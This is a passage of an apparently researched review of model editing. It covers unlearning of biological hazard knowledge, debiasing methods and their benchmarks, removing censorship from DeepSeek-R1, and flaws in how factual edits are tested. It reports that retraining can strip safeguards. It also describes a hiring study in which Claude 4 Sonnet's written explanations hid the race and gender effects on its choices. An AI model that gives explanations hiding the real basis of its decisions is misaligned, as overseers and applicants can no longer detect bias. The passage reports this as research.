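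The filtered models did poorly on WMDP's biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what models with added safeguards could withstand, and that several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier methods. The researchers also prepared versions of the WMDP questions that limit the use of clues in the wording, so such clues are less likely to have affected this result than the neuron study's comparison of answers.

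The unfiltered model was only modestly good at biology, scoring 50% on the public questions. This experiment can't rule out that a much larger model could infer some of the missing knowledge from related material.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. *Circuit breaking*, which like RMU disrupts the activations that harmful text produces, helped prevent this, so it complements filtering. No combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. They also tried training on synthetic documents, the technique for implanting false claims, but it added no protection at this scale.

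### What else the model forgets

RMU lowers the average MMLU score only slightly, but it causes large losses in subjects close to the removed knowledge. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply, even though those parts of MMLU cover introductory material. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if two of them fell by 30 points each, the average would fall by only about one point, which is the drop the table shows for Zephyr.

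Wikipedia text, used as the retain set, gives RMU little information about where harmless virology ends. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to make a better retain set, but they found that RMU worked better without them, because text too close to the forget set reteaches the model what it is supposed to lose. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to RMU's random target vector, which disturbs all features of the activations alike, and proposes disturbing only selected ones.

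The trigger mechanism also worsens answers to harmless questions. The survey on cyber defence describes models that treat words from the forget set as triggers wherever they occur. A nurse who asks about vaccine storage and mentions a dangerous virus could therefore get a worse answer.

Removing knowledge of some subjects may do more harm than good. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for WMDP but did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the gain in safety would justify losing the knowledge. In cybersecurity, defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the general public and the original to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked, but this works only while the company keeps the weights private.

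## Removing social and political bias

Prejudice is harder to target than knowledge of a subject such as virology, which a developer can identify using texts about it. A prejudice is a tendency across many answers, most of which look harmless on their own. Before removing it, the developer needs a way to measure it and has to decide what score a fair model would get.

### StereoSet and its scores

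Researchers have tested many debiasing methods on *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a benchmark of 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a context and three ways to complete it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the stereotype is "soft", the anti-stereotype is "determined", and the third option is an unrelated word such as "fish". Workers in the United States wrote the items, and an item stayed in the set only if at least three of five other workers agreed on how to label its options.

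The tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to the three options. The *stereotype score* (SS) is the percentage of items on which the stereotype is more probable than the anti-stereotype, and its ideal value is 50. The *language modelling score* (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the unrelated one, and its ideal value is 100. A model that guesses at random gets a perfect stereotype score, so Nadeem and colleagues combined the two into one number, called ICAT:

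$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

An ideal model scores 100, a random one 50, and a model that always prefers the stereotype (or always the anti-stereotype) scores 0.

The combined score can rise while the model gets worse at language. Suppose a model starts with a coherence (LMS) of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, and an edit brings these to 78 and 50:

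$$90 \times \frac{40}{50} = 72 \qquad\qquad 78 \times \frac{50}{50} = 78$$

ICAT has gone up by six points, even though the model now prefers nonsense in 22% of comparisons, up from 10%. In this example, ICAT rises as long as coherence stays above 72. The more biased the original model, the more coherence it can lose without lowering ICAT. If the stereotype score had started at 70, coherence could have fallen from 90 to 54, close to random guessing, without lowering ICAT.

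The stereotype score also does not measure how strongly a model prefers one option. A model that strongly favoured the stereotype in half the items and the anti-stereotype in the other half would score 50, the same as a model with no preferences.

### BiasEdit

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, trained small editor networks, like those in MEND, to calculate weight changes that reduce stereotypes. MEND's editors learn from a correct answer. A stereotype has none, so BiasEdit's editors learn to make two sentences equally probable:

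$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{s}} \,\|\, P_{\text{a}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{a}} \,\|\, P_{\text{s}}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{\text{old}}_{\text{n}} \,\|\, P^{\text{new}}_{\text{n}})$$

Here $P_{\text{s}}$, $P_{\text{a}}$ and $P_{\text{n}}$ are the model's predictions for the sentence with the stereotype, the anti-stereotype and the nonsense word. The first two terms shrink as the edited model's predictions for the stereotype and anti-stereotype get closer. The last term penalises any change in the predictions for the nonsense sentence, which is meant to preserve the model's language ability.

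The editors learned from one part of StereoSet, and Xu and colleagues tested them on another part with different descriptive words. These are the results for gender, with ICAT calculated here from the two averages:

| Model | Stereotype score | Language modelling score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 93.4 → 84.6 | 64 → 84 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 94.6 → 89.8 | 58 → 87 |
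| Mistral-7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 93.6 → 84.8 | 56 → 78 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 95.8 → 82.4 | 53 → 81 |

The stereotype scores came much closer to 50 than they did with four older methods, most of which left them above 60. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language ability as little to none, but the share of comparisons in which Llama3-8B preferred nonsense rose from 4% to 18%. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, fell from 70% to 65%, although its other general test scores changed by less than two points. Removing the third term of the loss did far more damage, lowering the language modelling score by 28 to 62 points in the two models tested this way.

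Another of their tests raises a doubt about the benchmark itself. To check whether the edit still worked when the wording changed, they replaced the descriptive words in the test items with synonyms from a dictionary database. The unedited models had gender scores between 45 and 53 on these items, compared with 66 to 72 on the original wording. Either the models' stereotypes are tied to particular words, or many of the automatic synonyms sound so odd that the comparison no longer measures much. Because the scores were already near 50, the edit had little to correct, and on Mistral-7B it moved the gender score further from 50, from 48 to 58.

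### Fairness Stamp

Making groups interchangeable can also introduce factual errors. If an editor equalises "mom" and "dad" everywhere, the model may treat them as equally likely to give birth. To avoid this, *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats each bias as a separate "fact", with a subject, a relation and an object, and edits only the biases on a list.

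Their method, Fairness Stamp, first looks for the layer that contributes most to a biased prediction. It does this by causal tracing, but swaps a word (such as "Mom" for "Dad") instead of adding random noise. The editor then adds a small two-layer network beside the MLP at the chosen layer and trains only this addition:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|P(k_i) - P(k_i')\big| + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_1 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_2$$

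The first term reduces the difference between the biased statement $k_i$ and its counterpart $k_i'$. $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps the model's overall predictions for the same prompts close to the original, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ does the same for plain prompts such as "Mom is a ___".

*Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives a fuller account and adds a test of whether the model keeps true statements about groups. On BERT, an older model with 110 million weights, Fairness Stamp lowered the gender stereotype score from 60.3 to 51.2 and kept 96% of the model's answers on the commonsense test. Eight earlier debiasing methods kept between 58% and 88%. ROME and MEMIT kept over 90% but left the stereotype score at about 60, so they preserved knowledge mainly by changing very little.

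The method worked less well on larger models. Llama-2-7B's stereotype score fell from 66.3 to 55.7, and more than a fifth of its commonsense answers changed. On GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues report that ICAT rose from 55 to 66 while the language modelling score fell from 93.5 to 84.5, much as in the worked example. (Most of the retention scores for BERT are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test of no more than a few dozen questions.)

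Switching off the first protective term ($\alpha = 0$) gave BERT an almost perfect stereotype score of 50.03, but its language modelling score fell to 58.5 and it kept only 44% of the commonsense answers. ICAT reflected this failure, falling from 68 to 57, but on the stereotype score alone this would have been the best result.

### Bias in simulated hiring

Choosing whom to interview is closer to the harm people worry about than completing fill-in-the-blank sentences. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They made versions of each CV that differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled whether the candidate was Black or White and male or female. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between matching versions.

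Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement on fair hiring. The instructions worked in a simple setting, where the four open-weight models had gaps of less than 2%, in line with earlier studies.

Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the text from Meta's page, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9% when they had to answer only yes or no. When the commercial models wrote a brief explanation first, the gap disappeared, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap was 12%.

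Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity in Meta's text, a suspected cause, left gaps of similar size, and the experiment doesn't establish where the bias comes from. Two of the four instructions explicitly prohibited favouring candidates from disadvantaged groups, but they failed to prevent it.

Removing names from CVs would not solve the problem either. In another test, the CVs were anonymous except for membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal more than race, but an edit aimed at race also removed most of this preference.

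#### What the written reasoning left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interview 10% to 11% more often. Changing the name and pronouns reversed its decision on 63 CVs, but none of its explanations mentioned this.

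In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her skills from a military IT career would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker", whose CV was identical, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Either explanation is plausible by itself, so a person reviewing one application at a time would have no reason to suspect bias. They would find it only by comparing decisions on matching CVs.

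#### Editing the race and gender directions

To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks re-centred activations on the midpoint between the groups, using the affine method described earlier. They found the race and gender directions with short machine-written decision scenarios, scaled each component by how much it normally varies, and applied the edit at every token and every layer. Projecting the directions out had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

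The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5% in every test, and usually to less than 1%. It also worked on the college test, even though the scenarios signalled race and gender in other ways, which is good evidence that the directions capture something more general than a list of names. The researchers could apply the edit only to the four open-weight models.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | Candidates accepted, realistic setting |
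|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The loss of general knowledge was small except in Gemma-3 12B. The acceptance rates deserve more attention than the paper gives them, since it explains the changes mainly as the correction of bias. If the rates for two groups of equal size are 12 percentage points apart, raising the lower rate to match the higher one increases the overall rate by only six points. Gemma-3 12B's overall rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient towards everyone, which an employer would probably want to know.

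The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening would normally use.

### Does reducing one bias increase another?

A model's representation of a nurse may combine gender, class and ethnicity, so an edit aimed at one could disturb the others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested this on ten models with one to seven billion weights. They applied four methods to each model, targeting gender, profession, race and religion in turn, for 160 edits in total. They scored every edited model on all four categories of StereoSet.

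| Method | What it does | Edits that lowered the targeted stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | Changes weights in the second-to-last layer | 72.5% |
| Prompt | Asks the model to avoid the stereotypes, with examples | 45.0% |
| "Activation patching" | Projects a bias direction out of the last five layers | 42.5% |
| "Logit steering" | Projects the same direction out of the second-to-last layer | 35.0% |

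The results were worse when measured by ICAT. Only 33 of the 160 edits (20.6%) significantly improved the targeted category. An untargeted category got significantly worse in about 151 of 480 cases (31.5%). Edits aimed at race lowered the ICAT score for professions by an average of 3.2 points, about as much as edits aimed at professions did.

Chance would produce far fewer significant results, but the benchmark itself may explain part of this. ICAT mixes bias with coherence, so an edit that makes a model generally less coherent lowers the score in all four categories even if no prejudice gets stronger. The average language modelling score did fall in seven of the ten models. Lost coherence can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Chand and colleagues compared the stereotype scores alone, many edits that lowered the score for the targeted group raised it for others.

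Some categories are also small. The test had 976 items about race but only 242 about gender and 78 about religion. If a model changes its preference on one religion item, the stereotype score moves by 1.3 points and, with a coherence of 90, ICAT moves by 2.3. Religion showed the largest spillovers in both directions, as one would expect from a noisy score. Chand and colleagues mention noise as a possible explanation, though they also suggest that models represent religion together with ethnicity and gender.

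The two projection methods may have removed the wrong direction. To choose the direction, the researchers took the differences between pairs such as "He is" and "She is" and used principal component analysis to find where these differences vary most. This analysis normally subtracts the average difference first, which removes what the pairs have in common. If that happened here, it would help explain why projection so often failed to reduce the targeted bias.

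Evidence from outside StereoSet suggests that spillover is real. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering behaviour A could change B without steering B changing A. They were also largely predictable from the unsteered model's activations, so a developer could check for likely side effects before applying an edit. The 31.5% figure is a poor estimate of how often one prejudice grows when another shrinks, but anyone who edits one kind of bias should test for the others.

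### Political slant

Researchers often measure political slant with questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass Test, which places answers on an economic and a social axis. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), such studies have consistently placed large models trained to follow instructions on the libertarian left. The usual explanation is that the people who rated answers during training held Western liberal values. More recently, researchers have questioned how robust these measurements are, partly because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

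Attempts to shift the slant by fine-tuning or steering have had mixed results. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) builds steering vectors from opposing responses to the questionnaire's statements and applies them across languages, adjusting the strength to the model's uncertainty to avoid overshooting. It measures success as

$$\Delta\text{Bias} = |\text{Bias}_{\text{original}}| - |\text{Bias}_{\text{steered}}|$$

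so any movement towards zero counts as an improvement. This makes the centre of the questionnaire the definition of neutral, and that centre depends on which statements its designers chose. There is also a risk that a vector built from these statements changes how the model fills in the questionnaire more than how it writes about politics elsewhere.

Training a model to write in a measured tone may not remove its political slant. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a model before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and argues that this training left the model's internal partisan structure intact. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder indicated that policy-related features did not drive the shift between the two versions. To test for a causal link, the researchers steered both versions along two policy features, including one for progressive advocacy, and three tone features, including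 one for an institutional voice.

### State censorship in DeepSeek-R1

Censorship is easier to identify than slant, because a tester can check whether a model refuses to discuss a documented event. The best-known case is R1, an open-weights reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, R1 answered questions on topics censored in China with approved Communist Party messages. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censors, and found that models trained on R1's output inherit the censorship imperfectly.

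Only some of this behaviour is in the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek trained the model under constraints set by the state, and that the official app adds server-side filters that interrupt or overwrite answers. Downloading the weights removes the filters but not the effects of the training.

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, trained the model further to remove the censorship and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports a test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human annotators and language models checked for evasive or sanitised answers. It also reports that the new model performed about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. The original already contained knowledge of many of the topics it avoided, so the training had to change its tendency to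 avoid them more than its knowledge. Other groups have removed the censorship by deleting the weights most closely associated with it, and they also report that benchmark scores stayed largely the same.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) independently tested DeepSeek's and Perplexity's 70-billion-weight versions in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. DeepSeek's version refused topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and Perplexity's generally did not. But when the researchers compressed Perplexity's version to 8 bits per weight, refusals in line with the Party's position returned. Compression rounds the weights, and the retraining may have changed some of them by too little to survive the rounding. Many people run compressed models to save memory, so a developer who tests only the full version could miss these refusals.

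### What should neutral mean?

The methods in this section define fairness differently. StereoSet and BiasEdit define it as equal probabilities, while the hiring experiment defines it as equal decisions about people with the same CV. Fairness Stamp also aims for accuracy by trying to preserve true differences between groups.

Suppose that 90% of the nurses in some country are women, and a model has to continue the sentence "The nurse said that". If the aim is equal probabilities, "he" and "she" should each get half, but an accurate model would give "she" about 90%, so the model can't meet both aims here. An accurate model could still pass the hiring test, because it could reflect the statistic and treat identical applications from a man and a woman the same way. Karvonen and Marks similarly say that their edit targets decisions and may leave a model's general associations in place.

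There is a good argument for equal probabilities even when the groups really differ. A model that always picks the most probable word would turn a 90% majority into 100%, so every nurse in its stories would be a woman. The argument against is the childbirth example, where equal probabilities are false. Nadeem and colleagues' illustration falls between these cases. They say an ideal model should assign equal probability to "Our housekeeper is a Mexican" and "Our housekeeper is an American", but the true proportion surely depends on where the household is.

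Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because someone still has to decide which true statements count as biased. Chen and colleagues use "Mom is more likely to take care of the child" as an example of a bias to remove, though it is true on average in most countries. Their objection must be to the expectation it creates about individual mothers and fathers, which is a moral judgement that statistics can't supply. GPT-4 wrote the statements for their test of knowledge worth keeping, and people checked them, so the boundary between bias and fact reflects the choices of both.

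Equal outcomes can also mean either the same decision regardless of an applicant's group or the same interview rate for each group. If 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another meet the requirements for a job, a screener who ignores group membership interviews 60 and 40. Swapping the names on the CVs would change nothing, so the screener passes Karvonen and Marks's test, but the interview rates differ by 20 percentage points. Making the rates equal would require different standards for the two groups. Some people would defend this as a correction for unequal opportunities earlier in life, and others would call it discrimination.

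Political questions make the choice even harder. Accuracy is a workable standard for removing censorship, because whether the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square took place is a question of fact. For questions without a factual answer, such as the right level of income tax, an editor could give each side equal space, match the spread of opinion among voters, or have the model decline to take a position. Giving equal space requires a list of the sides, matching voters requires choosing a country, and declining requires deciding which questions are still open.

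## How edits are tested and what they damage

For several years, researchers reported near-perfect scores for factual edits that would often have failed in ordinary use, even though facts should be easier to test than political slant because the tester knows the right answer. The usual tests gave the edited model help that no user provides, and they missed much of the damage the edits caused.

### Why early success rates were too high

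Most early tests used *teacher forcing*. The tester gives the edited model the question and the correct earlier tokens of the answer, then checks only its prediction for the next token. The model never continues from its own output, so a wrong token can't affect the ones after it.

One edit is meant to make a model answer "University of Michigan" when asked where Watts Humphrey studied. Suppose that each word is one token and that the edit has only half worked, so the model is still most likely to begin its answer with "Trinity".

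| Answer token | Given so far, teacher forcing | Prediction | Given so far, free generation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (question only) | Trinity ✗ | (question only) | Trinity |
| 2 | University | of ✓ | Trinity | College |
| 3 | University of | Michigan ✓ | Trinity College | Dublin |

The usual score is the share of matching tokens,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}) = y^*_t\big]$$

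where $x$ is the question and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$ the correct answer. Here it comes to 67%, although a user would read "Trinity College Dublin". Even an unedited model would probably get credit for "of", since little else follows "University".

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such help matters. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, made one edit at a time to correct Llama-2-7B-chat's wrong answers, and let the edited model answer freely. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success, against the roughly 96% that earlier tests suggested. Harder questions explain little of the gap, because on zsRE, an older benchmark, the average over three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when only the test method changed.

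They also changed the test conditions separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. Arranged in sequence, their results show what each realistic condition costs:

| Condition added to the test | FT-M (fine-tuning) | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the usual test) | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 91% |
| Task instructions before the question | 94% | 93% | 91% | 41% | 84% |
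| The model continues from its own tokens | 80% | 85% | 79% | 4% | 59% |
| A judge model marks the whole answer | 75% | 78% | 70% | 0% | 48% |
| The model decides when to stop | 53% | 56% | 53% | 0% | 11% |

For every method but GRACE, the largest drop comes in the last row. The usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model would write after that. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating the name. Another answered "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". So part of the fall from 96% to 38.5% occurs because the model doesn't stop after the answer, not because it failed to learn the fact. A user would still notice the problem, but it may need a different fix.

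GRACE collapses for a different reason. It identifies an edited question by its activation, and adding a few words of instruction before the question is enough to move that activation out of range.

With 1,000 sequential edits, the average across all methods and models fell to 9.3%. FT-M reached 40.5%, and the other five methods averaged about 3%. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in batches of 20, later batches damaged the earlier ones, and each batch worked less well than the last.

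### Negation and true-or-false questions

An edited model can give the right answer when generating freely without having learned the fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with two simple changes to the question. They made 2,000 edits per dataset with each of nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", for which "English" is the wrong answer after the edit.

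These are the ranges over the nine methods for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Dataset | Gives the edited answer after "is" | Gives the edited answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% |
| zsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% |

Liu and colleagues write that every method collapses on all four datasets, but the models mostly passed this test on Wiki-Counterfact. They did worse on the reverse test. After an edit with a sentence ending in "is not English", the models completed the same sentence ending in "is" with "English" in 34% to 56% of cases.

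The result is less surprising given that these methods read the key at the last token of the subject's name, here "Darrieux". In these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Darrieux" is identical whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore adds the same change to the residual stream in both cases, and only the later layers could treat the two sentences differently. Some of the failure may also predate the edit, since an unedited model might complete "is not" with the same language it gives after "is".

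For the second test, the researchers asked the model whether a statement of the edited fact was true or false. The correct reply was always "true". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had given the edited CounterFact answers 65% to 94% of the time, depending on the method, but accepted the same facts as true only 27% to 37% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score near 30% suggests that the model was usually still judging by the old fact. On zsRE it accepted about half. A few scores rose instead, with the largest increase for the method EMMET on MQuAKE, from 38% to 74%.

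### Is the edit a shortcut?

Liu and colleagues explain both failures by comparing editing with *adversarial attacks*, in which someone makes a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker looks for the smallest change that forces a particular output, and the easiest one usually has nothing to do with what the picture shows. Locate-then-edit methods also look for a small change that forces an output. They train the model only on cases where it should say "English", so associating "Darrieux" with "English" is enough to meet the training objective.

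Liu and colleagues' argument is convincing for the way editors currently choose the new value, but their further claim that the problem is intrinsic to this kind of editing seems too strong. An editor could include negated and true-or-false versions of the sentence in the search for the value, so that a bare association no longer scored well. Whether one value vector can satisfy all these versions is an open question.

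The objection applies less to narrow training. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model to predict every token of thousands of texts that use the claim in different ways, and a link between two words helps little with that. In Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth, most of the implanted claims carried over to new tasks, which fits this view. But their inverse-cube gravity example shows that training on documents can also leave the old fact in place.

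The objection applies differently to steering. A difference in means is computed from a contrast between positive and negative examples, which locate-then-edit lacks. A vector trained by gradient descent to produce one kind of output has no such contrast to protect it. Simple steering adds either kind of vector regardless of what the sentence means, so a vector that makes a model sound more truthful may do so by changing its tone. All nine methods in the experiment were locate-then-edit, so the objection extends to training and steering only by analogy.

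### What locality tests miss

In a 2026 paper, much the same team examined the common shortcut of scoring locality against reference answers. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from zsRE's locality set, and its answers agreed with the reference for only 33% of them. On the other 67%, the test can't show whether an edit preserved the model's knowledge, because the model didn't give the reference answer even before editing.

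Exact matching and teacher forcing also measure knowledge poorly. Even when the model agreed with the reference, its wording matched exactly in only 0.5% of cases, since "MIT" doesn't match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Teacher forcing is more lenient, but it gave 40.6% for questions on which the model agreed with the reference and 37.6% for those on which it didn't. With so small a difference, the score can't show much about what knowledge an edit has destroyed. Most of it must come from the model completing familiar phrases.

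CounterFact's test checks only whether the old answer remains more probable than the new one, so it doesn't depend on exact wording. But an edit could turn a correct answer into nonsense and still pass, provided it didn't produce that particular new answer. Liu and colleagues also varied how strongly the editing methods protect other knowledge, and the standard locality scores hardly changed.

They propose dropping the reference answers and comparing the two models' predictions for the token after the question $q$:

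$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,f_e(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

This measure is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows with the size of the change. They add measures based on token rankings, which are easier to read as percentages. All of these measures cover only the start of the answer, so they may count a harmless change of wording and miss a later error.

Even a better score depends on which prompts the tester uses. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates neighbouring prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of an edited prompt's tokens. It then compares the model's final activations on these prompts before and after editing, with 100 meaning no change in direction. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 99.6% for edit success but only 68 on the noisy prompts. It scored only a little higher, 76, on real prompts about related subjects. That result may matter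 more, because nobody can type the noisy prompts.

### Why a small change might do large damage

ROME and MEMIT change few weights, and AlphaEdit is designed to avoid directions that stored facts use. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the damage still spreads.

A layer's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, a pattern they call *dimensional collapse*. Let $s_k$ be the typical size of the activations along direction $k$, measured from their average, and $c_k$ the shift an edit causes along it. The relative change is

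$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{s_k}$$

Suppose an edit shifts the activations by 0.01 along each of two directions. If the activations typically vary by 10 along the first, the shift is a thousandth of the normal variation and probably harmless. But if they typically vary by only 0.0001 along the second, the same shift is a hundred times the normal variation. Differences this large occur in real models. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activations varied about four million times as much along the strongest direction as along the weakest.

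The theory rests on three assumptions:

1. The activations are very unevenly spread over the directions.
2. Each edit is small enough for its effect on the activations to be roughly linear.
3. The directions themselves stay the same from one edit to the next.

If successive edits also push the same way, the distortion along a weak direction after $T$ edits is about $T$ times the distortion from one edit.

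The measurements clearly support the first assumption, but the third held only for strong directions. With AlphaEdit at layer 30, the ten strongest directions hardly moved after one edit. When the comparison covered the first 2,000, the similarity was 0.003 after the first edit, 0.940 after the second and 0.002 after the fourth. These jumps suggest that the weak directions are poorly defined to begin with. Ren and colleagues argue that the instability makes matters worse than their formula predicts. That is possible, but the instability also means that the formula fails for the directions it is meant to describe.

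The link between $R_k$ and behaviour is weaker still. A single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit pushed $R_k$ above 1 in about 99.9% of directions at most of the layers tested, yet the edited models still worked. MEND, which fails sooner than the other three, pushed it above 1 in fewer than 0.4% of directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over a series of edits, reliability tended to fall as $R_k$ rose, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Distortion and failure both grow with the number of edits, so a strong correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and don't claim that the weak directions carry important information.

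### From one edit to more than a thousand

Their experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. The edited models wrote their own answers, and a judge model decided whether each meant the same as the correct one. In a check of 250 cases, people agreed with the judge 96% of the time. This was the reliability on zsRE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where "all" means the full set of more than 1,000 facts:

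| Edits made | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 3% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

MEMIT gives little warning. A developer who tested it after 500 edits would have seen a model that had barely changed since the tenth. (The experimenters made the edits one at a time. MEMIT was designed for large batches, and Yang and colleagues also found that it worked best when it made all the edits at once.)

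Ren and colleagues measured harm to reasoning by editing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, and giving it five sets of mathematics problems. The unedited model averaged 53.5%.

| Method | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 50.7% | 0% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% |

None of the edits involved mathematics, so a score of zero means the model had stopped functioning. AlphaEdit barely changed the mathematics score, and the average on three broader tests fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%. The paper's summary, that weight edits "consistently damage core LLM capabilities", is therefore too broad for its results.

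AlphaEdit's edits worked less well in the reasoning model, with a reliability of 46%. The case studies suggest this is because an edited model could predict the new answer as its next token, but then recall the old fact while reasoning and abandon the new answer. In other cases, it made up an explanation to support the new answer.

### Editing against retrieval

The comparison also included a simple retrieval method called SCR. These are the scores on zsRE after all the edits, again for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

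| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME, MEMIT, MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The study defines locality as agreement with the unedited model's answers, so the unedited model should score 100%. Its score of 14.3% shows that the experimenters instead measured agreement with reference answers, the practice that Liu and colleagues criticise. AlphaEdit's locality score of 8.4% is still a loss, but from a baseline of 14.3% rather than 100%.

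The advantage is largest in the portability column. A model that reads the new fact in its prompt can use it as a step in reasoning, but a model edited with AlphaEdit rarely can. The gap is similar for news events with several connected details. The experimenters used GPT-4o to split each event into simple facts for the weight editors. The model edited with AlphaEdit then answered 14% of questions about the events, compared with 53% for SCR.

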